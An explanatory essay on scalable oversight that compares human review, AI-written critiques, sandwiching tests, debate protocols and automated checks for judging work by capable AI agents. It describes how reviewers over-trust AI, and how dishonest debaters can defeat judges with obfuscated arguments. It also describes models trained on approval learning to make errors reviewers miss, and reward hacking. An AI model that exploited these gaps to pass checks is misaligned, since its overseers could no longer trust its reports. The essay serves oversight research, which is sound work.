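# Human review, debate and automated checks: how ways of overseeing AI compare, and why they are combined in layers

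## What has to be checked, and three ways to check it

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how a limited overseer can judge work by a more capable AI system, while keeping the checking manageable as the work grows. The overseer may be a person, or a weaker AI model that people have more reason to trust. The subject now matters in practice because AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with access to tools, complete long pieces of work that their users could not always have done themselves.

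Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set up a case of this kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an AI agent the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public, along with six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to the model, time on graphics processors, a virtual machine and access to the open web. In one run, the question was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is suited to. The agent returned a research paper, its code and a single script to reproduce all the results. Someone or something then has to judge whether the paper is right.

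Running the script can confirm that the code produces the reported numbers, but the code may compare the new method with a weak baseline, or the agent may have tried many variants and reported only the one that worked. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) identify both problems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, as well as invented citations and runs that nobody can repeat. Of the 24 working research systems they examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% provided the random seeds or execution traces that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

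Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote the original papers to do the grading, since they had spent months on the same questions. This kind of grading takes experts days, which is why the study covers only two papers. In ordinary use, no such expert is available, because people usually give an agent a research question that no one has answered yet.

### A training signal or a decision to accept

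The term's meaning has shifted a little, from coping with limited human time to coping with limited human ability. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote two definitions in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used the term for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues used it for supervising systems "that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Bodkin and colleagues expect time to run short first, because the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it exceeds what an expert can understand.

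Oversight also has two uses, both listed in the entry *Scalable Oversight* on the forum LessWrong. It helps people evaluate what an AI system produces, and it supplies a training signal that resists reward hacking (scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure). A verdict used for training becomes a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to earn more of it. If the verdict is used only to decide whether to accept finished work, such as whether to publish a paper or send it back, the model doesn't change. The original authors' grading was used in this second way. One set of judgements can serve both purposes. For example, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses the same partial feedback from experts to estimate how well a system performs and to improve it.

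A check can pass bad work (a false acceptance) or turn away good work (a false rejection), and the harm each does depends on whether the check is used on a finished paper or in training. For a finished paper, a false acceptance puts a wrong result into circulation and a false rejection wastes six days of computing. Which is worse depends on the paper. In training, false acceptances are worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that they teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold a reward that a good answer deserved.

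When no program can grade a model's answers, the training signal comes largely from two procedures. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly. Human ratings are expensive, and developers typically collect them in advance, so as training changes the model, the ratings increasingly reflect how an older version behaved.

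Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with an AI model. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version, the rating model follows written principles. These can partly substitute for continuous human judgement, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). AI ratings cost much less than human ones, but Elasky and colleagues describe them as uneven in quality and brittle under adversarial pressure.

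Both procedures reward whatever the rater approves of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that approval is no sign of correctness on work that people systematically misjudge. The paper describes two ways to address this problem. Developers can train a model on tasks that are easier to supervise and rely on the skill carrying over, or they can use scalable oversight, which improves the reward signal itself, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that a person can judge.

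### When checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on checking work being easier than producing it. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, while solving one takes much longer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because the producer has to find a solution among a vast number of candidates and the checker looks at only one. Anybody with a checker could in principle produce a solution by testing candidates one at a time, so the extra work of producing is the work of that search. The P versus NP problem is whether a clever method can always avoid the search, and most computer scientists believe it can't.

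This argument is weaker than it looks. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so an intuition formed on those problems gives little guidance about problems outside the class. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* makes this objection.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains why the difficulty of checking an answer, compared with producing one, depends a good deal on how many correct answers there are. If a question has exactly one, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two, while someone who can only check candidates may need an exponential number of tries to find it. If there are many correct answers, the producer can pick an easy one, but the checker has to handle every borderline case that somebody else submits. For example, a program can output two structurally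 different graphs by giving them different numbers of edges, but deciding whether two arbitrary graphs differ in structure may take far more work.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do, and of tasks that are harder to check. A new diet can be proposed in one sentence but takes years to test. For some tasks the effort is similar, and checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, or a thorough set of test cases for a program, each further check takes almost no effort.

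In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth disputes the view, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that checking is generally easy. He thinks that most of the goods in his house are worse than they need to be in ways he would never notice, and that their makers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers cannot see. He also argues that a customer who receives a large block of code from a contractor could in theory verify it formally, but that specifying precisely what the code should do takes as much work as writing it. Similarly, a reader of a biology paper can look for statistical tricks or clumsy fabrication, but the paper does not contain enough information to show whether its result is true.

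Commenters on the post replied that checking a thing should be compared with producing one of the same quality, and that people gain enormously from relying on work they could not have done. One added that a good reviewer can reject whatever is too hard to follow and ask for a simpler version. That would leave only the flaws a reviewer misses while feeling sure. The commenter thinks these are rare when the reviewer is careful, while Wentworth thinks most products normally have them.

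The agent's research paper has parts on both sides of the line. According to Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, a reader who wants to establish that a paper's claims hold must find the central claims and the evidence for each, recover unstated assumptions, test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge the choice of methods, and keep track of the limitations. A reader may need only the abstract and a figure to form a first impression of novelty or importance, but judging validity requires following the whole chain of reasoning. Prose tends to hide that chain, and every new reader has to rebuild it from the beginning.

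Researchers often describe this split as one between crisp and fuzzy tasks, terms from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who discussed them in November 2024 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis and colleagues write that crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Checking whether the agent's script reproduces its numbers is a crisp task, while judging whether those numbers answer the research question is a fuzzy one.

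Some fuzzy tasks are easy. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues count many research tasks among them. This distinction may still be too coarse. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo, objects to treating "hard to verify" as one category, and a commenter there singles out tasks that are merely expensive to check, a problem that money can solve.

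### Human review, debate and automated checks

In human review, a person inspects the work and decides, either alone or with the help of AI-written criticism. For the agent's paper, a researcher reads the text, runs the script, opens the parts of the code that look suspicious, and recommends whether to accept the paper. An AI system might first list possible faults for the researcher to confirm or dismiss. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) credits human reviewers with good judgement of novelty, contribution and framing, all of which are fuzzy criteria.

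In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a judge, who can be a person or a model, decides which is right. Suppose the agent's paper claims that its new detector beats the existing ones. One system defends the claim. The other searches the paper and the code for a flaw and reports, say, that the new detector was carefully tuned while the older ones ran with default settings. The judge then checks that file. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole paper, as long as the debaters can narrow the dispute to a step the judge can follow. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) states the underlying hypothesis that in many fields it may be easier to find the flaw in a false statement than to confirm a true one directly.

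Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. For the agent's paper, the judge would hear only the defence. In some studies the experimenters assign the consultant an answer to defend, right or wrong. This makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice, because the consultant sometimes has to argue for a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting the system defend the answer it produced, and in the debate they let its opponent agree with that answer.

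An automated check, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a model that scores the work, involves no person. For the agent's paper, a program could run the script on a clean machine, compare the output with the printed tables and look up every citation. *The Story is Not the Science* recommends automating this kind of work, which human reviewers skip when a deadline is close. A model can also grade the whole paper. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agent access to a second agent, which was told to act as a qualified referee and saw only the finished PDF and a review form from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

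The strictest automated check is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) write in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that people can trust a proof without reading it if it passes this check and leaves nothing assumed without proof. The program cannot determine whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper being checked. An AI model can give an opinion on that, but it may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the paper.

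A developer can combine several kinds of check. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026), for example, proposes automated checks, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review of high-stakes claims. In this scheme, doubtful work moves up to a check that takes more effort, which is called escalation.

### Four yardsticks

Comparing such different methods requires common measures. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, uses scalability, faithfulness to what people intended, and robustness. The four measures used here overlap with these and give more weight to cost, because cost is what stops people from reading everything themselves.

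Cost per item is the money or expert time needed to reach one verdict. Careful human review of the agent's paper takes days of a specialist's time, whereas checking it with a script costs only the computing for one more run.

Some checks take preparation as well as work on each item. If preparing a check takes effort F once, and each item of difficulty d then takes c(d), checking n items takes F + n × c(d). For a test suite, F is large and c is very small. For a human reviewer who already knows the field, F is almost zero, but c is large and rises as the work gets harder. Gusev and Bernal Neira used agents, running on subscriptions that cost $800 a month, to produce material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programmes within weeks. At three working days each, which they consider short for a careful check, one person would need about 160 working days to check all 53 items. More reviewers would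 finish sooner, but they would not help with an item too difficult for any of them.

The expertise a check requires limits who can run it. Very few people could have graded the agent's paper as its original authors did, but many more can run a script and see whether it finished. The script still requires expertise at an earlier stage, because someone has to know the subject well enough to write the right tests.

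The last criterion is how easily work can pass the check without being good. Every check only approximates what people want, and *The Verification Horizon* describes how training widens the gap between the two. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained on human approval will make the kinds of errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A check's error rate may therefore be much higher on work from a model trained against it than on ordinary work.

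## The case for human review

Most other checks are attempts to reproduce human judgement with less human work. People write the test suites, decide what a scoring model should reward, and test that model by comparing its verdicts with human ones. Even in Constitutional AI, people write the principles. Shi, Christ and colleagues write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out that on matters of human preference, people are more accurate than an AI system by definition. Preferences also change, so a model that predicted them well last year may need those people to correct it.

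A person can also notice a fault that nobody thought to test for. Suppose that in the agent's research paper, all the altered tables in the test data come from a later year, so the date column reveals which tables were altered. A script that reruns the code would reproduce the reported numbers, but a researcher who opened the data might see the problem at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that tests leave such gaps because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent may do or every way it may fail.

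Some evidence suggests that people catch what models miss. Shi and colleagues gave people and models 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks such as recognising an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. Panels of three people working without help got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. The panel was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have scored 78%. The potential gain from pairing a model with people was also larger than from pairing it with a second model. The 12.7% figure would probably be lower on ordinary work, because the study deliberately chose tasks on which models do badly.

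Human review also supports accountability, because a named reviewer can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it if the agent's paper turns out to be wrong after a hospital or ministry has relied on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it, so a signature on a form is not enough. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. They found that writers tend to call for human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule the system. Jain and colleagues add that societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust with important decisions and of guarding against people who abuse that trust, but little such experience with AI raters.

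### What an hour of expert time covers

In the simplest form of human review, a person checks the work with some reference material and no AI help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, recorded how long this takes for code. OpenAI paid contractors, who had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, to review ChatGPT's answers. The code was typically short, and the contractors could run it and look things up. They took a median of about 50 minutes per answer but still missed many bugs that other contractors had planted, and language models caught considerably more. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs first to the contractors' short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular software library, for instance), and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

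Small judgements can also take a lot of time, because one person's verdict is often not accurate enough and several people have to judge the same item. Jain and colleagues recruited people online to check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. In the first round, each person rated about 25 sentences an hour, and their ratings were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among five or six people raised accuracy to 80.6%, but at that pace each majority verdict takes about 13 minutes of paid time in total. In a later round with harder sentences, the pace fell to about 14 an hour.

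Human review doesn't speed up when agents do. A laboratory that runs ten copies of an agent gets ten papers for ten times the computing bill, but its specialists have the same number of hours, and training another takes years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and proposes reserving their decisions for set points, chosen by how risky and how reversible an action is. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) describes a tool that directs reviewers to the AI-written papers most likely to be important or faulty. Both are sensible ways to ration time, but they remove part of the advantage of human review, because a person can't notice an unforeseen fault in work they never see.

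Extra review time also helps less when the work is outside the reviewer's field. A statistician may follow the agent's method but not know that nobody in the area still uses the baseline it beats. Mitchell and colleagues report that experts rely too much on AI especially when they are working slightly outside their expertise, as when an experienced developer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

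### Review with AI-written criticism

Confirming a fault that somebody has pointed out is usually easier than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built on this by training language models to criticise summaries of short texts. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The gain was similar for summaries that other people had written to mislead. Assisted reviewers took about as many flaws from the model's list as unassisted reviewers found in total. This implies that assisted reviewers added fewer of their own, perhaps because the model had often already listed the flaws they would have found.

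OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues presented in 2024, applied the idea to code. Training a critic requires examples with known faults, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic to write the kind they ranked highly. On code containing ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

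The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who started from its draft, and could delete or add comments, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone. Their reviews were no more complete than the critic's. The contractors' main contribution in this experiment was therefore to remove false alarms, and they deleted the critic's comments more often than they added new ones.

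OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism in hand, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without any criticism, this happened in 6% of cases. The comparison slightly favors the critic, because it selected which answers were reviewed again, but it suggests that a first human review misses many problems.

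In their work on rater assistance at Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues examined what the reviewer should see. Their AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, well ahead of the human majority verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%. Giving people only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

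The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output on these hard sentences:

| What reviewers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no significant change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | about 86% correct | significantly worse than with no help |

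Only the search results and quotations improved accuracy overall. When reviewers saw the AI's verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority vote of reviewers who had seen only the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study. Part of that gain may come from practice, because the reviewers could have taken part in earlier rounds. By a later round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. In that round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing reviewers the full output with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

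### The sandwiching test

Assisted review is meant to help people judge work they could not judge alone. This makes it hard to test, because the reviewers cannot tell whether they succeeded. Ajeya Cotra, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a way around this problem called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts, who only score the attempt at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, lay people try to get good medical advice from the model and doctors score the results. The hope is that a method that works for groups at several skill levels will keep working when the model surpasses the experts too.

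A commenter on Cotra's post thought the problem was centuries old and still unsolved. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve has to work with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. The commenter expected an owner trained in law to produce a much better contract than the two could together.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early, simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with a model to answer 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from secondary school to professional level. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. People using the model scored about 10 percentage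 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The sample was tiny, with five participants per task. The researchers excluded one from each task because that person did far better unaided than the other four (84% against 57% on MMLU) and so was hardly a non-expert.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) later examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU half of the result. Participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong (4.5 against 5.6 on average), and accuracy was highest when they had sent none. This fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. The strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it involves no checking, and its advantage shrinks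 as the model comes to know everything the person knows. The pattern did not appear on QuALITY, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand, so that result is harder to dismiss.

### Reviewers who know the system is usually right

Recchia and colleagues also ran experiments in which reviewers knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In a preliminary study, 192 people each discussed four difficult questions with a language model that was right 75% of the time. The half who went straight into the conversation were right 69% of the time afterwards, significantly less often than the model they were checking. The other half first read arguments for both possible answers and were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that reading both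 arguments raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

The main experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked over several weeks on 48 two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and revised their estimate. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Finally, participants researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

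The group with the research questions was right 73% of the time and the group without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 without doing any research would have scored 75%, so participants who spent about 16 hours each on research did no better on average.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. In their written explanations, many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it, which may explain the increase. One participant, faced with a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Finding nothing is good evidence that there is no error if a thorough search would have exposed one. But a lay person's 20-minute search on evidence law is a weak test, and participants treated it as a stronger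 one. Experts who looked at the 12 wrong answers judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

These reviewers were laypeople working on two-way questions with a 2023 model, and Recchia and colleagues say stronger methods or expert reviewers might do better. But experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

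The larger study by Shi and colleagues, with 416 raters and newer models, found a similar problem in other tasks. One form of help showed raters the model's three best answers in random order, each with a short reason but without the model's confidence. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong, human panels' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form of help split the task into parts and asked people to fill in what the model was unsure of. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions its model got wrong fell by a similar amount. In practice, the model had often filled in nearly everything, and raters mostly reviewed its entries.

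Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions and did not establish that the help caused the fall. If it did, the usual practice of evaluating assistance by average accuracy is misleading. A laboratory that measured only average accuracy would conclude that the second form of help worked, although its reviewers had become worse at catching the model's errors, which was the reason it needed them. When panels reviewed detailed unsafe plans for an agent, for example, they recognised 89.7% as unsafe without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the form of help.

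### Losing the skill to review

Mitchell and colleagues think the damage builds up over time, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. An agent's user has to approve one step after another, and after enough routine approvals stops reading the steps closely. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept the user's knowledge fresh. People who learn a field with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to check it. If developers then train the model on approvals from tired users, it may also learn to produce work that looks easy to approve.

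The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation in general, but for AI agents they rely partly on early studies and users' accounts of their own boredom. Jain and colleagues' results point the other way, since the unassisted accuracy of their pool of raters rose after many of them had worked with an AI assistant. However, those raters were still checking facts themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that agents will take over that work.

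Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents change faster than people can adjust to them. They partly accept a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but users seldom read explanations in detail, and an explanation can anchor them to a wrong answer.

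Their remedies fall into six groups:

- **Friction:** reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Choice of decisions:** the agent asks for approval only where judgement matters, presents related actions together, and leaves mechanical properties to automated checks.
- **Monitoring of reviewers:** the organisation watches for signs such as approvals that get faster while the work gets harder, and plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.
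- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and practise telling fluent output from correct output.
- **Scheduling:** breaks, rotation and shifts limit fatigue.
- **Roles:** reviewers have the relevant expertise, gain nothing from approving, and face no targets that reward speed.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should have to give reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree, and that someone should audit a sample of the agreements.

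Mitchell and colleagues have not tested these measures together, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's answer already looks insufficient alone. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment did this, and their views still shifted towards GPT-4's mistakes. They had little knowledge on which to base a first opinion, so the measure may work better for experts. Monitoring amounts to surveillance at work, and employers could use the data to judge performance. Most of the measures, including unaided practice, breaks, second reviews and audits, also take up experts' time, which is already too short. An organisation that adopted all of them would get better verdicts but review fewer items.

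## The case for debate

Directly reviewing AI-written work takes a person more time as the work gets longer. Debate is meant to avoid this. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other until their disagreement comes down to one small point that a person can settle.

In the simplest version, both systems answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers run these debates during training, and users can later get answers without a debate.

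In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. All the possible points and counterpoints would form an enormous tree, but the debate follows a single path through it, leaving out topics such as Bali's beaches and the Alaskan summer.

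The judge can learn from a single path through the debate only if both sides choose their moves well. A beginner at Go can't evaluate the moves of two professionals but can count the score at the end of their game, and the winner is probably the better player. Similarly, a debater that drops its first answer, Alaska, halfway through and proposes Hawaii should lose, because a well-trained system would have opened with its best answer.

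The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. The results so far are mixed. Theorists have worked on the narrower question of what rules would let an honest debater win, and on what kinds of problem.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Suppose one system, the defender, claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are 78,498. It must state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. Because the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and the opposing system, the challenger, points to a wrong one. The defender then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number remains, and the two systems disagree about whether it is prime. The judge does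 some simple arithmetic and tests that one number, without having to count the primes.

Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations will reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations of a physical process over an astronomical number of steps.

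Debate lets a judge settle many more problems than the judge could with only one system. A judge who sees one system's answer and the evidence for it can settle only problems in NP, where that evidence is easy to check. If a second system argues against the first, the judge can also learn that the first has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further exchange can extend the range of problems the judge can settle, up to PSPACE if longer questions are allowed longer debates.

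The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, the challenger has to know which count is wrong and may have to count the primes itself to find out. Counting them is easy up to one million but hopeless when the upper limit has hundreds of digits. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE.

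### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates, many about physics problems, in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The dishonest side found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later settle on whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions an earlier saved copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued.

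They found no way to stop obfuscated arguments, which are wrong arguments whose flaw neither the opponent nor the judge can find with reasonable effort. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but no fast method for finding them is known. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors and splits the claim in two: there is none below some number X, and there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't reliably tell which without factoring the number. If the debate moves to a smaller range, the dishonest debater is almost certainly right that it contains no factor.

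To the judge, a long dishonest argument looks much like a long honest one. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it contains a mistake but can't say where.

A judge who knows that factoring is hard might see through the RSA example. Barnes and Christiano found that people could build equally confusing arguments for all the physics questions they studied, where the judge has no such clue. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then supports the subclaim with another one chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false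 assumptions to support almost any conclusion, without needing to know which assumptions are false.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They think many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments. For example, an expert with years of experience may be right to feel 90% sure of something but unable to write out steps a layperson could check.

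### Debating a procedure that both sides can carry out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only a little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if its dishonest opponent has unlimited computing power. They debate the result of following a long set of instructions, some of which may call for human judgement, such as "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws".

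In the basic version, the debaters repeatedly halve the procedure:

1. The defender claims that carrying out all the steps leads to a certain result.
2. It describes the state of the work at the halfway point, in enough detail for someone to continue from there.
3. The challenger says whether the mistake comes before or after that point.
4. The defender describes the halfway point of the disputed half, and the challenger chooses again.
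5. When only one step is left, the judge checks whether it leads from the state before it to the state after it.

A procedure with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. An honest challenger can always choose the correct half, because it can carry out the first half itself and compare the result with the defender's description. If they match, the mistake must be in the second half. The judge needs at most one human judgement, because only the final disputed step might require one. But the judge must check that each of the 20 or so descriptions is a valid state, and the descriptions can be long.

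A second version uses cross-examination to avoid this reading. The defender writes out every step, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and whatever it depends on. In both versions, the number of human judgements stays the same however long the procedure is. For example, a person rating contracts to train a model would see a small, fixed number of sentences, regardless of the contract's length. In the 2018 scheme, the number of judgements could grow as a power of the number of steps, according to the version of the paper published in 2024.

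This count assumes that a question always gets the same answer, but people disagree. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore have the defender estimate how people would answer. In their example, a system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because it estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study. The defender wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

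The number of ratings now depends on how sensitive the final result is to the individual judgements. If a small shift in the probabilities of people's answers can shift the probability of the final result by up to K times as much, the number of ratings grows with K². It still doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The paper's protocol requires 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 ratings of the disputed step, which is almost 20 million when K is 1. Proofs often use generous constants for convenience, so a practical version might need far fewer ratings, but we can't tell from the theorem how few.

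The honest debater must also be able to produce a complete argument that a patient person could in principle check from start to finish. For its research paper, the agent would have to justify every choice of data, baseline and setting in advance. This requirement avoids obfuscated arguments by excluding claims that the debaters can't argue for in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still listed the general problem as future work in the slides for their conference talk.

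### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting large claims into smaller ones, but had the challenger estimate the probability of each subclaim instead of finding the false one. The defender then picks a subclaim and says whether the challenger's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last level a human judgement decides. The defender earns points for being right about the direction of an error, and more points for bigger errors.

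Suppose a conclusion depends on all of 100 subclaims being true. Exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The challenger can say that one is false and that each is equally likely to be it, which gives every subclaim a 99% probability of being true even though the conclusion is certainly false. To earn many points, the defender would have to find a subclaim whose probability the challenger got badly wrong. But almost any subclaim it picks will be true, so the challenger's estimate will be only one percentage point too low. If the defender hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

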